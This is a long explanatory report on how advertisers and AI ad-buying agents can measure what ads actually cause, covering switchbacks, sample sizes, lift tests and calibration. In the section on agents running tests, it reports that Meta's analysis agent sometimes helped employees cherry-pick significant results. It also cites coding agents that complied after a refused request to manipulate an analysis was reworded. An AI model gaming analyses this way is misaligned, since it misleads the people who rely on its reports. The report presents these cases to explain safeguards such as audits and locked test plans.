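A buyer that can't divide its market can switch its ads on and off over time, in a design called a switchback. A shop might flip a coin every Monday to decide whether to advertise that week, then compare average daily sales in the two kinds of week. The buyer can do this without the platform's help. The coin flip matters because an agent choosing the weeks might advertise when it predicted high sales anyway.

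The main source of bias is carryover: ads continue to affect sales after they stop. Suppose the shop sells $10,000 a day with steady advertising and $9,000 a day without it, but sales take three days to adjust. If the shop flipped the coin every day, many days without ads would still include sales from earlier ads, and many days with ads would come before the ads had their full effect, so the measured difference would be well under $1,000.

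*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows how much longer an experiment must run when the effects of one period carry over into the next. In the model it studies, the error of an ordinary switchback shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the number of periods, so halving the error takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times in a standard experiment. Discarding the data from just after each switch helps considerably. The shop could ignore Monday to Wednesday and compare the remaining days.

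Longer blocks give the effects of earlier ads time to fade, but they also leave fewer switches to balance out holidays and paydays. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central design problem. The best block length depends on how long the effects of earlier ads carry over, which the shop may not know. According to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), distinguishing between two possible carryover lengths can take an experiment more than 100 times as long as the carryover, which is more than 300 days for a three-day effect. Frequent switching may also keep Meta's delivery system in its learning phase, so that the test measures a worse campaign than the shop would normally run.

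### How many people a test needs

A test can be free of bias and still too small to be useful. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of sales per person, a measure of how much sales vary from one person to the next, and *d* is the difference the buyer wants to detect. The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5 percent chance of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of size *d*. Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

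Lewis and Rao calculated typical values from experiments with large American retailers. Sales averaged $7 per person during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, since most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. The ads cost $0.14 per person. If a retailer keeps half of each sale, the ads have to add $0.28 in sales per person to break even and $0.35 to earn a 25 percent profit on their cost. To tell whether a campaign earned that profit or only broke even, the retailer has to detect a difference of $0.07 per person.

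| What the retailer wants to distinguish | Difference per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| A 25% profit from ads that did nothing | $0.35 | 720,000 |
| A 25% profit from breaking even | $0.07 | 18 million |
| A 10% profit from breaking even | $0.028 | 113 million |
| A 5% profit from breaking even | $0.014 | 450 million |

The last row requires more people than live in the United States, and that is for one of the two groups.

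The 25 campaigns that Lewis and Rao studied were large by most standards. They cost $2.8 million in total, and the median one reached more than a million people. Ten were big enough to reliably show whether profitable ads had any effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50 percent profit from breaking even, and none could reliably distinguish a 10 percent profit from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that seemed to earn 20 percent could easily have lost 30 percent or earned 70.

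These results apply to big retailers and financial firms, and Lewis and Rao caution that small firms and new products may differ. The boot shop's sales vary much less because its customers place one $100 order or none. With 100,000 people in each group, its incremental ROAS of 1.5 has a plausible range of 0.9 to 2.1, which is wide but entirely below the 2.5 the shop needs. With 10,000 people in each group, the range would be −0.5 to 3.5, and the shop couldn't tell whether to keep the ads.

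For a given number of people, a test is most precise when half of them are held out from seeing the ads. Many advertisers hold out far fewer, and the median was 10 percent in the Facebook experiments that Gordon and colleagues studied. A test with a 10 percent holdout needs about 2.8 times as many people in total to be as precise as one with an even split.

### Marketing-mix models

A marketing-mix model is a regression that estimates how total sales depend on spending in each channel, usually from weekly data. It needs no data about individuals and can cover television, billboards and search ads together. It can also estimate how the return changes as spending rises, which a test at one budget can't.

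Heusch (2026), in *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments*, explains the two adjustments that most of these models make. The first, called adstock, spreads the effect of spending over several weeks. If the effect halves each week and is counted for three weeks, $1,000 of advertising counts as $571 in the week the shop spends it, $286 in the next and $143 in the one after. The second, called saturation, gives each additional dollar less effect than the one before it. The model then estimates how much revenue the adjusted spending produced.

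These models can mislead because advertisers don't choose their budgets at random. Suppose the shop spends $10,000 on ads in November and sells $50,000 of boots, then spends $20,000 in December and sells $100,000. A simple model would attribute the extra $50,000 of sales to the extra $10,000 of ads, a return of 5. If people buying presents would have raised December's sales to $90,000 anyway, the return on the extra ads was only 1. An analyst can add the month to the model, but can't add everything else that led the shop to expect a good December. Automated bidding makes the problem worse because it spends more whenever sales look promising.

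Konitzer adds that these models, like last-click attribution, can credit search and marketplace ads with demand that other ads created, because spending on those two kinds of ads rises when more people are already looking for the product. Even a good model usually gives one figure per channel per week or quarter, which is too coarse for an agent that changes individual campaigns daily.

Experiments can correct these models because they change spending for reasons unrelated to demand. Analysts usually reduce each regional test to a single return and adjust the model to match it. Heusch, of the online fashion retailer Zalando, proposes using the whole course of the test. Subtracting sales in one group of regions from sales in the other removes the effects of season, prices and other channels, which both groups share. How quickly the gap opens after the ads stop then shows how long their effect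 lasts, and tests at different budgets show how quickly returns diminish. Heusch recovered the true return this way in simulated data designed to fit the model's assumptions, which real sales may not fit.

### What changes when an agent runs the tests

An agent can make testing much more routine. *Meridian GeoX* (Jiao, Li and Sinn, 2026) describes free Google software that selects regions, analyzes the results and passes them to Google's marketing-mix model. SegmentStream users can set up regional tests from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent could also keep a test running permanently by rotating regions between advertising and holdout, a design that *Periodic Measurement of Advertising Effectiveness Using Multiple-Test-Period Geo Experiments* (Vaver and Koehler, 2012) proposed.

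An AI agent that runs incrementality tests can't make customers buy sooner. Haus, which sells such agents, acknowledges in *What is agentic incrementality testing?* that a seven-week experiment still takes seven weeks. The agent saves time on designing the experiment and making budget decisions afterward.

The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from Meta, where an agent helps employees analyze experiments on the company's products. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some sessions the agent suggested removing days with unfavorable results. Some employees wanted their experiments to succeed and asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?", and the agent occasionally gave it. An agent working for a marketing team that wants to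 defend its budget would face similar requests.

Meta had already prevented one common error by having fixed code calculate every number in the agent's reports. The problem was that the language model still chose which analyses to run. If the ads do nothing and an agent examines 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one looks significant. Analysts could always search for a good result this way, but it used to take hours and now takes seconds.

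An agent that checks a test at regular intervals and ends it at the first significant result also raises the chance of a false positive. That chance rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent with five checks and to about 25 percent with 20. Extending a disappointing test for another week raises it too. Some statistical methods allow continuous monitoring, but they require stronger evidence at each check.

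Small tests that find a significant gain also tend to overstate it. In the shop's test with 10,000 people per group, the true difference is $0.30, but only a difference of about $0.40 or more would count as significant, so every significant positive result would overstate the return by at least a third. An agent that ran many small tests and funded the winners would base its budget on overestimates, even though each test was properly randomized.

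Haus reports that 65 percent of its clients' tests lasting more than seven weeks beat the client's target, compared with 44 percent of those under four weeks. It takes this as a sign that longer tests capture more of the effect. It also finds that about a quarter of the lift from some kinds of ads arrives after the campaign ends. Haus may be right about longer tests, but the clients who ran them may have had better ads or bigger budgets, and extending tests that were close to the target would produce the same pattern.

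An agent that manages several channels can also distort a test through its routine adjustments. Suppose the shop stops its Meta ads in half the regions. The agent detects weak sales there and raises its Google bids in those regions to compensate. Sales recover, so the Meta ads appear to have done little. Changing the Google budget by the same proportion in every region would have distorted the test much less.

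If the agent stops Meta and TikTok ads in the same regions, the shop can't tell which channel caused the drop in sales. Choosing regions at random, separately for each channel, avoids this on average, but a planned layout is safer when there are few regions. *Multibrand geographic experiments* (2016) arranges tests of many brands in a kind of checkerboard, where each brand advertises more in half the regions and each region gets more ads for half the brands. An agent could use the same layout for channels.

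Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for searches across outcomes or dates, exclusions made after the fact and extended tests. Employees and the agent may look at any data when investigating a fault, but decisions should rest on the outcomes, success criteria and duration chosen in advance. A shop could store its test plan where the agent can't edit it and, until the test ends, block changes that affect only some of the tested regions. Instructions alone may not be enough. Daley and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which coding agents first refused to manipulate an analysis, then did so when the request was reworded.

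### What testing costs

The most obvious cost of a holdout is the sales lost by not advertising to it. BCG's *Measuring Incrementality in Next Best Action Programs* notes that this creates tension with teams that focus on short-term revenue. But the cost depends on whether the ads work, as *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) observes. In the boot shop's test, spending another $20,000 on ads to the holdout would have brought in $30,000 in sales, of which the shop would have kept $12,000 before paying for the ads, so the holdout saved it $8,000. If the incremental ROAS had been 4 instead of 1.5, the holdout would have cost the shop $12,000 in profit.

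Delay is harder to avoid. An agent that waits seven weeks for each result will act slowly, but otherwise it has to rely on older tests of different ads or of another season's boots.

Small advertisers have the fewest options. With 10,000 people per group and $0.20 of advertising per person, the boot shop can reliably detect only an incremental ROAS of about 2.8 or more, which is above its break-even point of 2.5. Waiting for more customers could take years, but the shop can spend more on each person. Doubling the spending to $0.40 per person lowers the minimum detectable ROAS to about 1.4, if the second $0.20 works as well as the first. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the sporting goods retailer could have gotten the same statistical power for $5,000 instead of $30,500 by advertising twice as intensively to only 6 percent of the people in the test.

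## Can the platform's own tests and corrections be trusted?

A lift test run by a platform is usually much more reliable than the platform's dashboard, but a buyer can check only part of it. Platforms also offer tests that compare two ads without a holdout, and models that predict what a lift test would have found. Both can be useful, but neither directly measures the effect of an advertiser's own campaign.

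### What a platform controls in a lift test

Suppose the boot shop asks Meta to run a lift test on its Instagram campaign. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Meta randomly assigns users to the eligible group or the holdout by much the same method as GrowthLoop, and shows held-out users the runner-up ad whenever the shop's ad wins the auction. It logs each person who has an opportunity to get the shop's ad and the time of their first opportunity. It then matches purchases from the shop to the people in the log and compares purchases per person in the two groups.

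| Step | What Meta controls | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Who is in the holdout | Whether the group sizes fit the split it requested, if it has them |
| Exposure log | Who could have gotten the ad, and when | Almost nothing |
| Outcome matching | Which purchases belong to which group | Its total orders, but not which group each buyer was in |
| Analysis | The statistical model and the wording of the result | The arithmetic, if it has the counts for both groups |

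There is good evidence that Meta assigns people randomly to the test and control groups in its lift tests. Burtch and colleagues compared the two groups in 3,204 tests from the spring of 2025 on 86 characteristics, including age, gender, device and 72 numbers that summarize what Meta knows about a person for ad targeting. About 5 percent of the differences were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce. However, four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time, and no outsider could repeat the check because advertisers don't have most of this data.

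Outcome matching is harder to verify, and balanced groups don't guarantee that Meta matches orders at the same rate in both. Suppose the ads do nothing and each group places 2,000 orders. If Meta matches 70 percent of the orders in both groups, it counts 1,400 in each and correctly finds no effect. But people who click on an ad may leave a trace that makes their later purchases easier to match. If Meta matches 75 percent of the orders in the eligible group and 70 percent in the holdout, it counts 1,500 and 1,400 and reports a lift of about 7 percent. The shop's own records would show 4,000 orders in either case, so they wouldn't reveal the error.

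Meta also changes how it matches purchases. Rijo (2026), in *Meta Pixel will count more conversions from Nov 12*, reports that a new method runs on the shopper's own device and applies by default to advertisers already sending data. Such a change needn't bias a lift test if it affects both groups equally, but it could make a test from December look better than one from October.

The wording of a result can mislead an agent even when the numbers are right. Meta calls a result "highly conclusive" when its model puts the probability that the ads had a positive effect above 90 percent. That is a low threshold, since roughly one in ten tests of useless ads would meet it if the model had no prior assumption either way. It is also the wrong threshold for a budget decision. The shop's earlier test found an incremental ROAS of 1.5, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 2.1. That result would count as highly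 conclusive under Meta's rule, although the shop needs 2.5 to break even.

A regional test avoids most of these problems, because the shop knows where its ads ran and can count the sales itself.

### An error that lasted a year

AdExchanger's *Facebook Conversion Lift Measurement Issue Goes Undetected For 12 Months* reports that a code error in Facebook's lift tests undercounted conversions for several thousand advertisers between August 15, 2019 and August 31, 2020. The missing conversions came from people who had received ads on Facebook's apps, according to B&T's *Facebook To Compensate Aussie Advertisers Over 12 Months Of Inaccurate Data*. The error therefore made the ads look less effective than they were, and may have led advertisers to cut campaigns that were working.

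Facebook fixed the error in September 2020, disclosed it that November and offered some advertisers ad credits. It decided case by case who would get them, and Marketing Dive reports that it relied on its own analysis of how the error had affected each advertiser's spending. While investigating, Facebook reportedly found another fault, which in fall 2020 affected the probabilities in tests of several campaign versions.

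The error cost the platform money, so it is unlikely to have been deliberate. But it lasted a year, even though thousands of advertisers had the results and their own sales records. Facebook had correct data the whole time. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) used tests from the same period and avoided the error by taking data from an earlier stage of Facebook's system.

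### Why a comparison of two ads is not a lift test

Meta also offers A/B tests, which compare two versions of a campaign. Meta randomly decides which version each person is eligible to see, but its delivery system then aims each version at the eligible people most likely to respond to it. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

Suppose the shop tests a picture of its boots on a mountain against a picture of them on a city street. Each ad reaches 1,000 people:

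| | Mountain ad | Street ad |
|---|---|---|
| Hikers reached | 800 | 200 |
| Hikers who bought | 32 (4%) | 10 (5%) |
| City shoppers reached | 200 | 800 |
| City shoppers who bought | 2 (1%) | 12 (1.5%) |
| Total buyers | 34 | 22 |

The street ad did better with both hikers and city shoppers, but the mountain ad wins the test because Meta showed it mostly to hikers, who buy more boots. The shop can't correct for this, because Meta doesn't report who the hikers are.

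Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found such a pattern in a recruiting campaign for the City of Detroit. In 2018 they tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram, all with the same target audience of adults aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. The ads reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who got ads for jobs in a domestic violence unit, but 47.4 percent of those who got ads for patrol officers. Two public service ads, included for comparison, differed more. Women made up 57.0 percent of the audience for one about school attendance and 50.8 percent for one for a police athletic league.

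A gap of five points is modest, and gender alone would be easy to adjust for. Braun and Schwartz are more concerned about traits that the platform uses for targeting but doesn't report. They also point out that adding a holdout to each ad doesn't fix the comparison. Each holdout measures one ad's effect on the people that ad reached, but the difference between the two lifts still mixes the effects of the picture and the audience.

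Burtch and colleagues later measured divergent delivery on a much larger scale. They counted a difference between two audiences as large if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold:

| Type of test | Number of tests | Large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Lift tests | 3,204 | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 22% |
| A/B tests with the same audience and budget, aimed at conversions | 8,173 | 14% |
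| A/B tests with the same audience and budget, aimed at awareness | 612 | 5% |
| Same as above, with one still image per ad and about one view per person | 3 | 0% |
| Older A/B tests with those settings | 17 | 3% |

Part of the 22 percent comes from advertisers who deliberately gave the two versions different audiences or budgets. But even with identical settings, the imbalance was much greater when the advertiser's goal was conversions than when it was showing the ad to as many people as possible. An ad-buying agent's goal will usually be conversions.

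Only three of the 181,890 tests used the settings that nearly eliminated the problem. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field study of comments on social media posts, describes what it takes to follow this advice. The researchers gave each version the same budget, launched all the ads at once and tried to show each person only one. They also spent enough over several weeks to reach nearly everyone in the audience, which limited how much the delivery system could select who saw the ads.

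Researchers disagree about how far careful settings can solve the problem. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how other researchers have described these tools. Burtch and colleagues read this work and Braun and Schwartz's as suggesting that nobody can isolate the effect of an ad's content, which they consider too pessimistic. But they agree that balance is never guaranteed. Advertisers can check only age and gender, and Burtch and colleagues found that even small imbalances in these were a warning of imbalance in traits advertisers can't see.

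Divergent delivery isn't always a problem for the buyer. If the shop only wants to know which ad to run on Meta, it may not care whether the picture or the audience made the difference, since both will be part of the campaign. But it would be a mistake to put the mountain picture on posters because of this test.

Meta's A/B tests count only attributed conversions, which is a more serious problem for an agent. In an example from Burtch and colleagues, version A costs $250 and gets 20 conversions, while version B costs $180 and gets 30. B wins because its conversions cost $6 each instead of $12.50, but it may simply have reached more people who were already about to buy. An agent that ran hundreds of such tests and always kept the winner could keep getting better at finding those people, while describing its method as experimentation.

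### Predicting the effect of campaigns that nobody tested

Most campaigns never have a lift test. Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) uses past tests to estimate what a test of another campaign would have found. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 998 large Meta experiments by American advertisers that began between November 2019 and March 2020. Most of the experiments measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases. Reports often give the number of experiments as 2,226, but that figure counts each combination of experiment and outcome separately.

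PIE works in three steps:

1. For each past experiment, the platform calculates the number of extra conversions per dollar that the ads caused.
2. A machine-learning model learns how this number relates to other facts about the campaign. Some are known in advance, such as the budget and target audience. Others are known only afterward, such as the share of people who got the ad and the number of last-click conversions.
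3. For a campaign without a holdout, the platform enters the same facts, and the model predicts the extra conversions per dollar.

Last-click conversions are a poor measure of what ads caused, but they can still help predict it. If experiments show that travel campaigns typically cause half as many bookings as last-click attribution credits to them, a model trained on those results can learn to halve the figure for similar campaigns that weren't tested.

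Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on experiments they had not used to train the model. They measured accuracy with R², giving more weight to expensive campaigns. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than using the average for every campaign, and negative for worse ones.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
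| PIE with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
| PIE with settings and the conversion rate of the eligible group | 0.46 |
| PIE with both of these and seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| PIE with all available information | 0.88 |

On average, last-click attribution credited the ads with 1.33 times as many conversions as they had caused. The ratio was 1.2 in e-commerce, 1.5 in retail and 2.0 in travel. This is some of the best available evidence on a figure close to the ones Meta shows advertisers, though the figure leaves out view-through conversions and the data are more than six years old. Meta also found that advertisers' own attribution systems undervalue its ads by 31 percent, but that finding doesn't apply to Meta's last-click count. An agent that raised the count to correct for undervaluation would make the error worse.

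#### Where the predictions get worse

PIE is less accurate when a new campaign differs from those in its training data. R² was 0.72 for advertisers with no experiments in the training data, compared with 0.87 for advertisers that had some. It fell from 0.81 to 0.56 when the model predicted travel campaigns using data from other industries, and from 0.86 to 0.30 when it predicted small advertisers' campaigns using data from larger ones. The last result rests on only 55 cases, but it suggests that PIE may predict poorly for the boot shop.

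Accuracy also fell from 0.81 to 0.60 when the model used experiments from 2019 to predict those from 2020. All the experiments started within about four months, so this comparison covers only the last weeks of 2019 and the first weeks of 2020. Holiday shopping may explain part of the drop. A model that loses this much accuracy between December and January needs a steady supply of new experiments.

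The model also needs results from many experiments. With 50, its R² was only 0.37, and it took 400 to reach 0.72. Few advertisers could run that many large tests, so in practice only a platform can build such a model. The buyer then has to trust the platform to choose and update the experiments.

#### How much better are the decisions?

Gordon and colleagues also measured how often each method would lead to a different decision from an experiment. Suppose an advertiser continues a campaign only if it causes at least one conversion per $100 spent. If a $100,000 campaign causes 500 extra conversions in an experiment but a model predicts 2,000, an advertiser relying on the model would wrongly continue it. Across a range of thresholds, PIE led to a different decision from the experiments in 8 to 12 percent of cases, and last-click attribution did so in 12 to 20 percent.

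This improvement is much smaller than the jump in R² from 0.19 to 0.88 suggests. Last-click attribution exaggerates what the ads caused, but it ranks campaigns fairly well, so it often puts them on the right side of the threshold. Its errors mostly favor the platform, though, because many campaigns pass on last-click figures but fail on the experimental results. PIE's errors are split more evenly between approving bad campaigns and rejecting good ones.

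The researchers work or have worked for Meta, and Moakler owns stock in the company (Nordqvist, 2026, *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales*). Gordon and Zettelmeyer now hold positions at Amazon alongside their university jobs. The paper discloses these ties and warns against assuming that the results apply to other platforms, particularly search engines, where people who click on an ad often already intend to buy.

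### How the platforms use experiments to correct attribution

Amazon uses a version of PIE in its multi-touch attribution, which divides credit for a sale among several Amazon ads. Suppose a shopper gets an ad for a brand, then an ad for one of its products, and buys the product. Last-touch attribution gives the product ad all the credit. A machine-learning model might give the brand ad 0.3 and the product ad 0.7. Amazon uses experiments to decide how much weight each method deserves. In an example from *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution*, the weights are 0.6 for last touch and 0.4 for the model, so the brand ad gets

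0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

and the product ad gets the other 0.88.

The two credits still add up to one full sale, even if the shopper would have bought the product without either ad. Amazon says it aims to show the relative effects of an advertiser's ads. If one campaign caused $2,000 in sales and another $6,000, their shares of the credit should be 25 and 75 percent. The shares would be the same if the campaigns had caused only $200 and $600. An agent could reasonably use these shares to move money between Amazon campaigns, but not to decide whether to spend the money on Amazon ads at all.

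Meta's incremental attribution, the setting Loomer compared with standard attribution, comes closer to estimating what the ads caused. Meta developed it independently of PIE, but Gordon and colleagues say it uses a similar approach. According to Meta's documentation, which Social Media Today quotes, advertisers can use the model's predictions both to read results and to direct ad delivery.

Meta's *Building a suite of truth* (2026) reports that advertisers who used the setting for delivery saw an average improvement of 46 percent, based on 37 lift tests by 30 advertisers in 2024. Lift tests are the right way to check such a product because a holdout doesn't depend on the model's predictions. However, Meta included only tests in which at least one version of the campaign had a statistically significant effect. Leaving out the others may have raised the average, and 37 tests is a small sample.

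Using the same predictions to deliver ads and to report their results creates another risk. If the model overestimates the effect of ads on one group of people, the delivery system will show more ads to that group, and the report will count the predicted sales as a success. PIE's R² of 0.88 doesn't rule this out, because the campaigns in that study weren't optimized to raise the model's predictions. Detecting the error would require a new holdout.

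Google offers less detail. Its *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* says that data-driven attribution "calibrates using incrementality signals", which doesn't specify how much the experiments change the credit. Google's lift tests are also harder to access, and an agent can't simply request one, as it can on Meta. *About Conversion Lift* tells advertisers to contact their Google representative because the tool isn't available for every account.

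### What outside checks cover

Several organizations and laws give buyers some protection against false figures, but most of them deal with whether ads appeared, not whether they worked.

| Check | What it mainly covers | Who pays | Does it verify what the ads caused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Rating Council accreditation | Whether a company follows set standards when it counts ads, views or fake traffic | The company under audit | No |
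| Verification firms such as DoubleVerify | Whether ads were visible, reached real people and appeared next to acceptable content | Mostly advertisers, sometimes publishers and platforms | No |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Access to prices, measurement tools and data from the largest platforms | The platform | No, but the data could help |

The Media Rating Council (MRC) is an American industry body whose members include media companies, advertisers and agencies. Independent accountants examine a company's methods, and the council decides which of the company's metrics to accredit. Accreditation applies to specific metrics, so a platform may report an accredited count of ads shown alongside an unaccredited return on ad spend (ROAS). A display ad usually counts as viewable if half of it is on the screen for at least one second, whether or not it leads to a sale.

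According to the Amazon paper, the retail advertising guidelines that the MRC and the Interactive Advertising Bureau published in 2024 strongly recommend randomized experiments for measuring causal effects. Auditing a platform's lift tests against such guidelines would be valuable because auditors could look at the assignment and matching that advertisers can't see. The audit would still certify the method, not the result of any one test.

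Verification firms have a better incentive than platforms when the advertiser pays them. But they often charge by the number of ads they measure, so they too earn more when the advertiser buys more. Some also sell tools for choosing ads. On closed platforms such as Meta's, they depend heavily on data the platform supplies, and a firm can process a platform's log correctly without being able to tell whether the log is complete.

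The Digital Markets Act has applied to the largest platforms in the European Union since March 2024, and it covers the advertising services of Google, Amazon and Meta. These companies must give advertisers daily information about the prices and fees for their ads. On request, they must provide free access to their performance measurement tools and to the data advertisers need to verify the ads independently. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

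These duties help a buyer confirm that it got the ads it paid for. But they don't require a platform to withhold ads from a random group, so the buyer can't tell from the data what the ads caused. The most useful data would be the list of people in each group of a lift test, which would let the shop compare the groups using its own orders. Privacy law makes it hard for a platform to share that list.

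### Reasons to trust the platforms anyway

Platforms depend on repeat business, and large advertisers can catch them if they exaggerate. A retailer that runs its own regional tests would soon notice if Meta's lift tests always gave much higher returns. Meta would then risk losing a customer that spends millions of dollars a year. That risk also protects small advertisers if Meta uses the same system for everyone. The protection is weaker for errors that vary by an advertiser's industry or size, since a large retailer's test reveals little about how Meta matches purchases at a small boot shop.

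Legal liability gives platforms another reason to be careful. A platform can defend a gap between its reported ROAS and the true figure by pointing to its published attribution rule. It would have more trouble defending a knowingly falsified lift test, because it presents the result as a measurement of what the ads caused. But the threat of liability can take a long time to have an effect, as the lawsuit over Potential Reach shows.

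Facebook and Meta have also helped publish research that makes their own figures look bad. In July 2016, two Facebook employees joined Gordon and colleagues in releasing an early version of the first study comparing lift tests with other methods, based on 12 experiments. Later papers with Meta authors found that last-click attribution doubled the apparent effect of travel ads and that more than a fifth of the audience differences in A/B tests were large.

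This record is good reason to believe that Meta's researchers take the problem seriously. It is weaker evidence that the figures in any particular account can be trusted, because other teams and other software produce them. Much of the research also recommends tests and models that Meta offers, and nobody outside Meta knows what research the company has chosen not to publish.

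## How should an agent use feedback from an interested party?

An agent should usually use experimental results to correct a platform's reported return before moving much money. But in some cases it can accept the figure, ignore it, or use it only for a narrow purpose such as detecting a fault. The right choice depends on what the buyer can check and how stable the platform's error is.

| Policy | When it is reasonable | Example for the boot shop |
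|---|---|---|
| Accept the figure | The shop can check it, or no plausible error would change the decision | Meta's bill for last week's ads |
| Ignore it | The figure has little connection to the true return, or the shop has a much more precise measurement | Google's ROAS on searches for the shop's own name |
| Correct it | Experiments on similar campaigns show how large the error tends to be | Meta's ROAS on a type of campaign the shop has tested before |
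| Use it narrowly | The error is about the same on both sides of a comparison | Two similar pictures in one Meta campaign |

### Choosing among the four policies

A figure can be good enough to act on even if it is wrong. Suppose the shop keeps half of each sale, so it needs a ROAS of 2.0 to break even, and Meta reports 1.5. If Meta's figure is more likely to be too high than too low, the shop should cut its ad spending even without knowing the exact error. This reasoning fails if many people see the ad and then buy the boots on a marketplace, because in Konitzer's model such purchases can hide most of an ad's effect. The problem is smaller for a shop that sells only on its own website.

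An advertiser can also accept figures it can't check if the platform gains nothing by misreporting them. An and colleagues describe strategically timed click reports as practically undetectable, but under their peer-validated rule, a platform no longer earns credit by reporting a click late. The advertiser could then trust the click times, but it still wouldn't know whether the clicks caused any sales.

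Ignoring a platform's figure makes sense when it is weak evidence of what the ads caused. Google reported very high returns on ads that the furniture brand James & James ran on searches for its own name, and the brand spent heavily on them. According to AdExchanger, the brand found through a marketing-mix model that these ads brought in little new business, so it moved to other keywords.

In most other cases, some weight is better than none. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker whose data come from parties that want a favorable decision. The more the decision depends on the data, the more those parties inflate them. Platforms' figures become less informative because some platforms inflate more than others and a buyer can't tell which. If they all inflated their figures by the same amount, the buyer could subtract it.

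In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a naive buyer gives the figure a weight of 1, so each extra point reported raises its estimate by a full point. Once the platforms have reacted, the buyer might settle on a weight of 0.7, which is also the weight that best fits the data. They prove that the buyer would do better to commit to a lower weight, such as 0.6. The platforms then inflate less, and the weight that best fits the data rises to 0.75, but the buyer has to stay at 0.6 to keep the benefit. The best weight to commit to is still above zero.

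One boot shop can't influence how Meta counts, so it should give Meta's figures whatever weight fits the shop's past experiments. A company whose agent manages millions of ad accounts might influence how platforms count, because they would have a reason to respond to how the agent weights their figures.

Detecting faults requires the least trust in the platform's figures. If Meta's count of purchases drops from 80 a day to zero while the shop's own orders hold steady, the tracking pixel has probably broken. A jump in cart additions without more orders suggests bots. *The week AI agents got the ad account* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 75.6 percent of marketers say they have lost ad budget to bots, but only 5.3 percent have a dedicated system for checking.

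Comparing two ads on one platform removes errors that affect both equally, such as a generous attribution window, but not the effect of showing the ads to different people. An agent can instead request a lift test with a separate holdout for each ad. Burtch and colleagues explain that Meta picks the winner by drawing 10,000 values from its range of estimates for each ad and counting how often one ad is cheaper. The agent should check that count as well as the winner, because an ad that wins 5,500 of 10,000 draws is barely a better choice than the other.

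### A worked example of calibration

Calibration means correcting a reported figure using what experiments have shown about its error. Suppose Meta reports a ROAS of 5, and past lift tests suggest that 40 percent of the reported return is incremental. The first estimate of the true return is therefore 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. The share varied between tests, so the agent gives this estimate a standard deviation of 1.0, meaning there is about a two-in-three chance that the true return is between 1.0 and 3.0.

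A new lift test then gives an incremental ROAS of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5. The agent weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. The old estimate gets a weight of 1/1.0² = 1 and the new test gets 1/0.5² = 4:

(1 × 2.0 + 4 × 1.0) / (1 + 4) = 1.2

The combined estimate is that each dollar of ads brings in about $1.20 in sales, with a standard deviation of about $0.45. At a 50 percent margin, the shop keeps $0.60 of that, so it loses about 40 cents on each ad dollar. It needs $2.00 in sales per ad dollar to break even, and there is only about a 4 percent chance that the campaign is profitable. The agent should cut spending, even though Meta's figure of 5 looks excellent.

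The same test result would count for more or less depending on its precision:

| Standard error of the lift test | Weight on the test | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 20% | 1.8 |

The agent could ignore Meta's figure if it had the most precise test, but the least precise test hardly changes the estimate. Chen and Lim (2026) reach a similar conclusion about choosing between marketing-mix models in *When Predictive Fit Misleads*. Precise experiments improved the choice, but imprecise ones should not override clear evidence that one model predicts sales better. Both work for Measured, which sells experiments, so the warning about imprecise ones is not in their employer's interest.

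The estimate of 1.2 doesn't show how far to cut, because it is an average over all the spending. Chen and Lim note that the return on an additional dollar matters more for moving money. If the shop has to quadruple its spending to double the sales its ads cause, the last dollar returns 0.6, and the most profitable budget is 9 percent of the current one. One test can't confirm that relationship, so the agent would do better to halve the budget and measure again.

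### When the 40 percent stops being valid

The 40 percent figure applies to particular campaigns at a particular time, and it can become wrong even if the ads don't change. Suppose Meta narrowed its definition of a click and its reported ROAS fell from 5 to 4, while the ads caused as many sales as before. The correct share would rise to 50 percent, but an agent still using 40 percent would lower its estimate from 2.0 to 1.6.

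Product launches, holidays, market shocks and a new mix of ad channels can also make an old correction invalid, according to Li and colleagues. A change of audience, such as a shift from new customers to remarketing, can do the same. A large budget increase is another reason to test again, since the extra ads may reach less interested people.

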